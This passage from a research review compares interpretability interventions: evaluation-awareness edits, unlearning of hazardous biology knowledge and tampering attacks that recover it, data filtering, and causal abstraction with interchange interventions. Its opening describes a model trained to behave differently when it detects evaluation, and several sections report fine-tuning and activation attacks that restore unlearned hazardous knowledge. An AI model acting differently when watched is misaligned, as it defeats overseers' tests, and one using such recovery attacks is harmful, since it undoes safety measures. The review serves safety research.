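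It is harder to establish whether the belief itself causes the behaviour, and doing so requires combining interventions at different levels. If a prompt that looks like a test changes behaviour because the model recognises it as a test, suppressing that recognition should remove the difference in behaviour between that prompt and an ordinary one. Abdelnabi and Salem's figures allow a rough check. When they suppressed awareness, the gap in compliance between invented and real institutions shrank from 33.5 to 24.2 points in QwQ and from about 9 to 6 in Distill-Qwen, but grew from 17.4 to 26.2 in Qwen3. The same edits had removed most stated awareness on a separate set of prompts, so much of the effect of an invented name seems not to depend on what the edits suppressed.

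The clearest positive result comes from a model that Hua and colleagues (2026) trained to write type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. According to Feng and colleagues, steering the model towards deployment made it behave more as it would in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a cue that it was being evaluated. This shows that an internal edit can override a model's recognition of a test when its behaviour is known to depend on that recognition, but not that refusal in ordinary models depends on it too.

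## Has knowledge been removed if it returns under another intervention?

After unlearning, a model no longer shows the targeted knowledge, such as hazardous biology. The information may be gone from the weights, or the weights may still contain it in a form that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The difference matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can alter.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal precisely. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the answer if

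$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different if the true answer had been 1949. Researchers can't calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so they intervene and check whether the knowledge comes back.

### Prompt attacks and tampering

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the prompt and six on the activations or weights. The table shows accuracy for five of the methods on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test, where guessing scores 25%.

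| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of attack, restoring more than 30 percentage points within 16 training steps for every method that had left the model useful. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but the text its models produced was often not fluent.

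Fine-tuning also matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models in the study. Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests even for models that users can reach only through prompts, as a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve.

A small individual project, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested representation edits and weight changes separately. A model unlearned with RMU scored 28% on WMDP-Bio. Removing one direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations, raised this to 54%. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised it to 70%, close to the original model's 73%. But the model's reasoning supported only 40% to 47% of the sampled answers that became correct after an intervention, compared with 60% to 63% of answers that had been correct all along.

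Higher multiple-choice scores don't always mean that knowledge has returned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. TAR's rise to 36% is therefore weak evidence of recovered knowledge, although the scores above 60% are harder to dismiss.

### Traces in weights and activations

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a model without restoring the behaviour. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined the value vectors of MLP neurons, some of which promote recognisable groups of words, such as "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". They found 285 vectors tied to specific concepts in two models, and confirmed that adding noise to a vector damaged answers about its concept much more than answers about other concepts.

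Unlearning by fine-tuning changed the models' answers substantially but hardly changed these vectors, whose cosine similarity to the originals stayed at 0.999. Hong and colleagues also damaged a concept's vector directly. This erased nearly all of the vector's associated words but changed the answers less. In Llama-2, the new answers overlapped with the originals by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 after fine-tuning. An unlearning method can therefore pass a test of outputs and fail a test of weights, or the reverse.

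They had chosen concepts with clear vectors, and fine-tuning may have changed other parameters that matter. Most of their adversarial prompts increased the activation of these vectors in unlearned models, which suggests that the prompts work by reviving suppressed knowledge. But the prompts increased the activation about as much in the original model, so the increase is not specific to unlearning.

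An intact vector doesn't show that the model still retrieves the fact. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested this by patching activations between models. They used a full model trained on facts about invented authors, a control model that had never seen the facts to forget, and the unlearned model. Let $\Delta_l(M)$ be the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when activations from model $M$ replace those of the full model at layer $l$. For each fact, the unlearning depth score is

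$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l(\text{control})\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{\Delta_l(\text{unlearned})}{\Delta_l(\text{control})},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l(\text{control})}$$

where the sums include only layers at which the control's activations noticeably lower the probability. A score of 0 means that the full model can still get the answer from the unlearned model's activations. A score of 1 means that those activations are no more useful than the control's. The score separated 30 models trained on the facts from 30 that were not, with an AUROC of 0.971.

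In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", decoding each layer's activations directly into words gave an erasure score of 0.801, but patching gave only 0.209. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can shift activations so that a fixed decoder misreads them, while the model's later layers can still use them. The result also depended on question type. A model trained to answer "I don't know" averaged 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type.

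Patching can also give a more favourable result than tests of a model's outputs. The best version of the unlearning method UNDIAL scored 0.871 under patching, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated the two groups of models. But it scored only 0.091 on tests of whether its outputs revealed the same amount about its training data as the control's did. Because the full model does the decoding, the depth score shows what information the activations contain, not whether the unlearned model could use it again.

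### Relearning or new learning

If fine-tuning on biology papers restores a model's score, the knowledge may still have been there, or the model may have learned it again from the papers. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested could prevent relearning, but the training data in those tests covered the unlearned topic. The result matters to anyone releasing a model, because an attacker can use the knowledge whether it was recovered or relearned. It is weaker evidence about whether unlearning had removed the knowledge.

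Deeb and Roger had proposed a control for this in 2024. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the held-out fifth. The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods when unlearning had preserved the model's other abilities.

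To check that the test facts couldn't be inferred from the training facts, Deeb and Roger applied the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. Its accuracy was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This check covers only the birthdays, so for real facts the argument depends on how well Deeb and Roger chose facts that were independent of each other. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on the birthdays, which suggests that facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. The recovery rate also doesn't correct for guessing, so if the original model scored 75%, a model that guessed would have a recovery rate of 33%.

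In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that relearning can revive old knowledge. They made a Llama-2 model forget ten invented authors, then tested whether fine-tuning brought back the authors' full names. Fine-tuning on requests for other authors' full names restored the forgotten names more effectively than fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors' lives. New learning can't explain this, because only the less effective text mentioned the forgotten authors. The form of the sentences mattered more than whom they were about. Rewording the facts in many ways before unlearning made them less likely to return.

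An earlier benchmark concluded that text on a related topic revives knowledge best, but most of that advantage disappeared in a later comparison that trained models for equal numbers of steps. The benchmark's related datasets were larger, so models had trained on them for more steps.

Failing to restore knowledge indirectly doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested a model edited to suppress a memorised secret. During 50 steps of training on related text that didn't contain the secret, the probability the model assigned to the secret stayed below 0.0026. Training on the secret itself restored it in one step, and a probe had detected the secret perfectly throughout.

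Another control is to retrain a model without the unwanted data, then measure how quickly it learns them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained models on five of the forgotten examples and found that those unlearned with either of two methods recovered sooner than such a control. After brief retraining in *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators produced less of the forgotten class than the control did on handwritten digits, but more on faces. These figures come from single runs, but they show why recovery is hard to interpret without a control.

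### Filtering data before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues built such controls on a larger scale by removing documents about hazardous biology before training. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a classifier to return some of these documents in the final stage of training. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no loss of general ability, but they scored at about chance on hazardous biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

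The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge at all, which is good evidence that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

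But when O'Brien and colleagues optimised changes to the filtered models' activations, multiple-choice scores rose substantially. Scores on questions that didn't list possible answers did not, so they suspect that the changes had made the models better at guessing. An attack on activations can therefore seem to recover knowledge that a model barely had.

Learning speed is also an imperfect measure of missing information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrote the attention weights of the unfiltered model without changing the function it computes. The model then recovered more slowly than the filtered one. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose an output depends only on the product $ab$ of two weights. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that product, one small step of gradient descent at learning rate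 $\eta$ changes it by approximately

$$-\eta\, g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

The weight pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ have the same product and so give the same output, but during training the product changes about 50 times as fast for the second pair. A difference in relearning speed may therefore reflect how the weights are arranged as well as what the model knows.

Other studies still find that filtering lasts longer than unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with individual medical tokens filtered out needed 13 times as much medical text to regain baseline performance as models treated with RMU. This advantage grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 1 billion parameters, combining filtering with suppression of medical knowledge during pretraining more than doubled resistance compared with filtering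 alone.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. In "Deep Ignorance", models trained on filtered data did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a passage containing the answer.

### Refusal and the route of an effect

Refusal is a simpler case because removing its direction from the activations is equivalent to removing it from the weights. Unlearning is tested at different levels by rewording a prompt, removing a direction or training on new text, and these operations are not equivalent to one another.

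Refusal is also not necessarily what hides unlearned knowledge. The individual project found a clean refusal direction in only one of its six models. Removing that direction reduced refusals from 98% to 0%, but WMDP-Bio accuracy did not recover, and the confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 points.

Even when interventions at two levels produce the same effect, they don't show how it reaches the output. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* for vectors that increase or decrease refusal in three models. Holding all the attention scores, which determine where heads read from, at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average. Fixing the values, which determine what heads copy, reduced it by 64%, and removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by 45%. These reductions add up to more than 100%,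 so they are not separate shares of the effect.

In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues compared three vectors produced by different training methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), but the circuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Steering alone, or the equivalent change to a layer's bias, would not show that the effect travels mainly through the values and MLPs. The study traced only the effect of the added vector, so the model may use a different route when it refuses without steering.

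## Can causal abstraction reconcile the levels?

Patching one carrier in the toy model changes the answer, but ablating it does not. Researchers can use causal abstraction to decide whether two such results conflict. They write down a short algorithm that the network might follow, specify which part of the network represents each variable, and work out which change to the algorithm corresponds to each intervention on the network. The results are compatible if a single algorithm correctly predicts both.

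### A network and an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The input is two pairs of binary digits, and the right answer is "true" if the digits match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model $H$ is an obvious algorithm that compares the digits within each pair, then checks whether the two results are the same.

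The low-level model $L$ is a small network. Two of its hidden units calculate $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which are both zero if the first pair matches and add up to 1 if it doesn't. Call their sum $p$, and let $q$ be the same quantity for the second pair. Later units calculate

$$|p - q| - 0.99p - 0.99q$$

and the network answers "true" if this is zero or less. The result is 0 if both pairs match, −1.98 if neither does, and 0.01 if only one does.

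An alignment connects the two models. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, with a function that converts the units' values into a value of the variable. Here "the first pair matches" corresponds to the first two hidden units, and it is true when they are equal. The later units correspond to no variable. Together, these functions form a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. A second map, $\omega$, converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

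$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the answer is "false". Setting the first two hidden units to the values they would have if the first pair were (1, 0) makes $p$ and $q$ both 1, so the network outputs "true". The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets the first comparison to "no match". The second comparison is also "no match", so the algorithm also outputs "true".

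Geiger and colleagues trace the equation to 2017 work by Rubenstein and colleagues, who asked when two causal models can both describe the same situation. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern showed that the equation can hold even if the high-level variables don't correspond to separate groups of low-level ones. Their stricter notion, constructive abstraction, requires such groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone does not reveal where the network represents each variable, so localising a behaviour requires the stricter version.

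### Interchange interventions and DAS

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance what a given activation stands for. Interchange interventions solve this by taking the replacement activations from a run on a known input. The experimenter chooses a base input and a source input, then runs the network on the base input while replacing the activations in one part of it with those from the source run. The experimenter also runs the algorithm on the base input, with the corresponding variable set to its value on the source input, and compares the algorithm's output with the network's.

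Unlike in ordinary activation patching, the algorithm now predicts the answer for each pair of inputs, so a patch that changes the answer can still count as a failure. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two models agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[L_{\text{part} \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{\text{variable} \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

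where $b$ is the base, $s$ the source and $D$ the set of pairs. If every base were its own source, IIA would only measure how often the network and the algorithm agree without any intervention.

IIA is one form of approximate abstraction, which replaces the all-or-nothing equation with a score. Geiger and colleagues define such a score by choosing a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. The score changes with these choices, so a network has no single degree of agreement with an algorithm.

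The part that corresponds to a variable need not be a neuron. Suppose a network must output 1 only if two binary inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and its two hidden neurons store the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ + x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad y_2 = -x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The next layer undoes the tilt, adds the two values and outputs 1 if the sum is 2. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). Taking $x_1$ from the source should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. Patching the first neuron gives a sum of only 1.77, so the output stays at 0. If the experimenter first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, replaces the first coordinate with the source's, and rotates them forward again, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. The activation-level and representation-level experiments give different results because no single neuron stores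 $x_1$.

DAS searches for the right rotation when nobody knows it. The experimenter chooses a layer, a high-level variable and a number of dimensions $k$. A matrix $R$ with $k$ orthonormal rows picks out a subspace, and the intervention replaces the base activation $h_b$ with

$$h' = h_b + R^\top(Rh_s - Rh_b)$$

so that the activation takes its coordinates in the subspace from the source and keeps the rest. The algorithm supplies the answer that the network should now give. Training adjusts $R$ to make that answer more likely while the network's weights stay fixed, and the experimenter then measures IIA on new pairs.

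### One language for several kinds of experiment

Geiger and colleagues use this framework to describe most of the operations that this report has compared. Each one tests a different high-level model:

| Experiment | High-level model | What agreement establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | the input determines the output | the two models give the same answers |
| Activation patching | the input sets a variable, which affects the output | the part plays that variable's role |
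| Ablation or concept erasure | the input and an on/off switch determine the output | how the network behaves without the part |
| Steering | a variable that the steering vector sets | how to control the output |

The switch in the third row represents whether the experimenter has ablated the part. It has no settings for the different values of a concept, so an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how. A successful interchange analysis also gives some control over the network, but control doesn't guarantee a successful interchange analysis, because steering can change activations that otherwise have the same value for every input.

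Researchers could also use the framework to compare the lists of causes they find at different levels. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" by identifying the landmark, looking up its city and reporting it. The word "Eiffel" would then correspond to the landmark variable, and both the output of a middle-layer MLP and a direction in the residual stream might correspond to the city variable. All three would belong to one mechanism, which researchers could test by substituting the city value from another prompt and checking whether the model names that city instead.

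But a shared language isn't enough to make the results agree. The table assigns a different high-level model to each operation, and two experiments support the same explanation only if a single algorithm predicts the results of both.

### The three carriers again

In the toy model, each of the three carriers adds 1 to a constant of 0.5 on input A and subtracts 0.5 from it on input B. An algorithm with one variable, "class A or B", answers yes for A and no for B. Its predictions depend on which part of the network corresponds to the variable.

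| Intervention | Score | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap all three carriers, A into B | 3.5 | yes | yes |
| Swap all three carriers, B into A | −1 | no | no |
| Swap one carrier, A into B | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Swap one carrier, B into A | 2 | yes | no |
| Delete all three carriers on A or B | 0.5 | yes | undefined |

If the variable corresponds to all three carriers, both swaps succeed and IIA is 1. If it corresponds to one carrier, only one of the two swaps succeeds and IIA is 0.5. Two carriers do no better, because swapping two from B into A leaves a score of 0.5. A researcher who only patched from A into B would have accepted any of the carriers as the variable's location. The failed swap from B into A shows that one carrier is too small a part.

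A second algorithm explains the swaps of single carriers. It gives each carrier its own variable, with the value A or B, and answers yes if at least one variable is A. When $k$ carriers have their A values, the score is $-1 + 1.5k$, which is negative only for $k = 0$. The algorithm therefore predicts the result of every possible swap, and it explains why one carrier with its A value is enough to produce a yes, while a no requires all three to have their B values. The two directions of patching looked contradictory only because the first algorithm could not represent a mixture of A and B values.

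The algorithm makes no prediction about deletion, because no input sets the carriers to zero, so that state corresponds to neither A nor B. Researchers could add a third setting, "deleted", and a rule that it produces a yes. The enlarged algorithm would be accurate, but nothing about classes A and B implies the rule, so researchers would have to see the result before adding it.

Disagreement between two interventions can therefore mean that a researcher has aligned a variable with too small a part of the network, or that one of the interventions lies outside the set that the abstraction covers. The first case calls for a larger part or a finer algorithm. In the second case, if ablation is the intervention outside the set, its result doesn't count against the explanation that patching supports, but that explanation doesn't cover the ablation either. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that constructive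 abstraction concerns states that the parts reach on actual inputs. Zero ablation and strong steering usually put parts into other states.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction can reconcile the levels only if the map between them is a fair translation. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago when they asked what makes a physical system run a particular computation. If any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost anything counts as running almost any program.

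The pair-matching task shows how a map can change the explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second system whose first intermediate variable, $d_1$, records whether the first pair matches. Its second, $d_2$, already contains the final answer, which the last step only copies. If we define a new variable that records whether $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal, it also records whether the second pair matches, so the same system also fits the algorithm that compares each pair and then combines the results. The translation loses no information, and interventions agree under it. But setting the comparison of the first pair in the new description means changing both $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the old one. Whether the system has found the answer by the intermediate stage therefore depends on which variables the researcher accepts.

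Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result. If the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under interventions whose values come from actual inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
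- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input. After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network supplies only a unique code for each input and a way to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers at random initialisation, if the numbers have unlimited precision. They acknowledge that the third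 can fail in some networks.

Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names occurred in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the reversible network aligned the algorithm with models of every size. IIA reached 100% even for randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, because it assumes that the network solves it.

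With flexible maps, IIA also stopped showing where the network made its comparisons. In a small network trained to compare pairs, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the comparisons were easiest to find in the earlier layers. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. For one algorithm, which copied the first input to a variable, IIA stayed near 50% with every map tested. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a particular training run will find it.

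### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS, because the theorem does not apply to them. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes the linear results look more informative, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The restriction also assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Geiger and colleagues consider the assumption too restrictive for a general theory.

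A second reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the flexible map on separate sets of names, IIA on the new names was low. The earlier high scores also came from held-out examples, but those examples used names that had appeared in training. Researchers therefore need to hold out whole categories of input, such as names, not just individual sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that researchers should consider generalisation and prediction when studying which maps to allow.

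Neither reply is enough on its own. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can join two directions that are unrelated in the network. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's number direction can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

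For example, suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Both nouns are singular, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Patching along the diagonal from "woman" into "man" adds 2 to each coordinate and gives (0, 1). The model now writes "are", although neither prompt was plural. Testing on new nouns would not reveal the mistake, because the gender neuron also encodes their gender.

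This resembles the dormant pathways in MLPs, but here the model uses the number direction on ordinary inputs, so the patch need not activate anything that is normally inactive. In this invented case, running the model without an intervention easily exposes the false algorithm, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" while the algorithm predicts "are". The check is less useful when the algorithm gives the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs and differs only in how it reaches them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS also found such features in language models, in experiments on agreement and two-digit addition. These experiments used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

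They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Liu and Chen's finding that DAS readily used planted pathways supports this.

### Many algorithms for one network

More than one algorithm can also pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that many algorithms can fit the same small network. Some of this variety is harmless. In the toy model, the one-variable and three-variable algorithms both predict the swaps they cover, and the first is a coarser version of the second. At the extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks that every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. The two descriptions of the pair-matching system are harder to reconcile, because they differ on whether the calculation has finished.

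In larger networks, usually no interesting algorithm fits completely. If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) suggests that a network may do different things on different inputs, in which case several partial algorithms together describe it better than any one alone.

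They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, written as $X+Y+Z=$, until it made no mistakes. They then used DAS to test seven algorithms at each layer. Three keep one number separate until the end, three add two of the numbers first, and one adds all three at once. Up to layer 4, the network represented each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, the partial algorithms had intermediate scores, and among those that add a pair first, the one that adds $X$ and $Y$ scored highest. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can combine $X$ and $Y$ before it reaches $Z$.

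The algorithm that computes the total directly necessarily scored perfectly at every layer, since it makes no claim about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both the faithfulness of each explanation, which is its IIA, and its strength, which is the share of inputs to which it assigns an algorithm with real intermediate steps.

To combine algorithms, they tested every pair of inputs in both directions and scored each pair 0, 0.5 or 1 for each algorithm. A single carrier in the toy model would score 0.5 on the pair A and B. A greedy procedure then assigned each algorithm as many inputs as it could while keeping the average score above a chosen threshold, and assigned the rest to the trivial algorithm.

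Combining algorithms helped most when the IIA threshold was high. On a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At 100% IIA in layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80% IIA, each algorithm covered all the inputs on its own, so a researcher who accepted that threshold could have defended any of them.

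Two patching experiments on the same layer can therefore identify different variables because the network takes different steps on different inputs. But the procedure groups inputs by their test results, so the inputs in a group may have nothing else in common. Without a rule for assigning inputs to groups, the combined algorithm can't predict which steps the network will take on an untested input. Both tasks had few enough inputs to test them all, which is impossible for ordinary text.

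### How far the framework covers weight edits

Under Geiger and colleagues' definitions, a weight edit is a soft intervention, which replaces the rule that determines a variable instead of setting the variable's value. They prove that soft interventions on single variables combine in the same way as interventions that set values. Interventions on different variables can be applied in any order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Setting a weight matrix to a chosen value is a soft intervention on a single variable if the matrix's output is treated as one variable.

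Edits that depend on the old weights fit less well. Adding $\Delta W$ twice gives $W + 2\Delta W$, so the second edit adds to the first instead of cancelling it. Geiger and colleagues can still represent such an edit, because their widest class of interventions contains every way of turning one causal model into another with the same variables. But because this class excludes nothing, it doesn't help identify which weight edits correspond to a meaningful change in the algorithm.

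The toy model shows what a useful correspondence would look like. Raising the constant from 0.5 to 1.7 makes the score positive however many carriers have their A values, which matches changing the algorithm's rule to "always answer yes". If the constant is instead lowered to −0.6, the model still answers yes to A (2.4) and no to B (−2.1), so the algorithm with one variable needs no change. But patching one carrier from A into B now gives −0.6, and the answer stays at no. In the algorithm with three variables, the rule has changed from "at least one A" to "at least two". A weight edit can leave every ordinary answer unchanged and still reverse the result of a patching experiment, and only the algorithm with three variables represents the difference.

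As normally used, IIA and DAS don't test this kind of correspondence, because the base and source runs share the same weights. A high score before an edit doesn't guarantee that the alignment will hold afterward. To include weight edits, researchers would have to state in advance how each edit should change the algorithm, make the edit, and repeat the interchange interventions on the edited network. For a ROME edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the algorithm's stored city would change and its other rules would stay the same. The changed algorithm would then have to predict the network's answers to questions about directions and nearby sights, as well as its response to the sentence used to make the edit.

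## What other ways of comparing or joining the levels have been proposed?

Causal abstraction requires a proposed algorithm that the network might follow. Three other approaches don't. The first is to change two parts of the network at once. The second is to split the weights into parts and work out which ones the network needs for each input. The third is a set of rules for stating what an experiment can show.

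### What patching one head at a time misses

Suppose that head A feeds head B and that a single number describes each head's output. Both numbers are 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally copies A, so $b = a$. An experimenter is considering two hypotheses about how the logit difference depends on the heads:

$$Y_1 = a + b \qquad\qquad Y_2 = a + b + a(b-a)$$

If she patches A to 1, B recomputes to 1, and both hypotheses predict 2. If she patches B to 3, A stays at 0, and both predict 3. Patching either one alone to other values won't distinguish the hypotheses, because the extra term is zero whenever $b = a$ or $a = 0$. But if she patches A to 1 and B to 3 together, the first hypothesis predicts 4 and the second predicts 6.

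Kadu and colleagues turn this into a general method. An experiment can distinguish two hypotheses only if they disagree about some internal state that the experiment reaches, and researchers can record those states before they look at any output. For the simplest connections, where B's output is a linear function of A's plus a constant, they calculated how much an experimental design must miss. Polynomials of degree 3 or less in two variables have 10 independent terms. Patching one head at a time can't detect $a(b-a)$ multiplied by a constant, by $a$ or by $b$, so it misses 3 of the 10 dimensions (30%). With five heads, it misses 40 of 56 (71.4%). Joint patching with four values per head misses none of them, but a full grid for five heads has 1,024 combinations.

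These percentages apply only to such idealised connections and to hypotheses of this form, so they don't measure the share of real mechanisms that patching misses. If the connection contains a normalisation step, only terms of degree 5 or more can go undetected, and if it contains a softmax, none can. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, patching one attention layer at a time always gave some evidence about every cubic hypothesis, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large under joint patching as under patching one layer at a time.

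Comparisons between designs can also go wrong when the interventions cover different ranges of strength. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching at first seemed to constrain some hypotheses less than single patching did, but the single patches had covered a wider range of strengths. When Kadu and colleagues matched the ranges, the number of such runs fell to 9. Researchers who compare interventions at different levels rarely have a common scale for matching their strengths.

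### Testing whether an effect carries over

Circuit analyses often measure a head's effect once and then assume that it stays the same when other heads change. Kadu and colleagues test this with four outputs:

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

$u$ and $v$ are replacement outputs for A and B, and 0 is a head's clean output. $T$ is zero if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Under the second hypothesis above, with $u = 1$ and $v = 3$, $T$ is $6 - 0 - 3 + 0 = 3$, because B's effect doubles from 3 to 6. Ordinary patching doesn't supply the first two outputs, so the test needs two extra runs for each state.

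They applied it to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, measured as a root mean square over 256 joint states. Individual states could deviate much more, and the largest deviation in a run had a median of 17.4%.

Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, then registered a replication on 24 new prompts. The contrasts met both size criteria in all eight sentence templates. But the registered rule also required a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, and most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise to measure. The researchers therefore still call the result exploratory.

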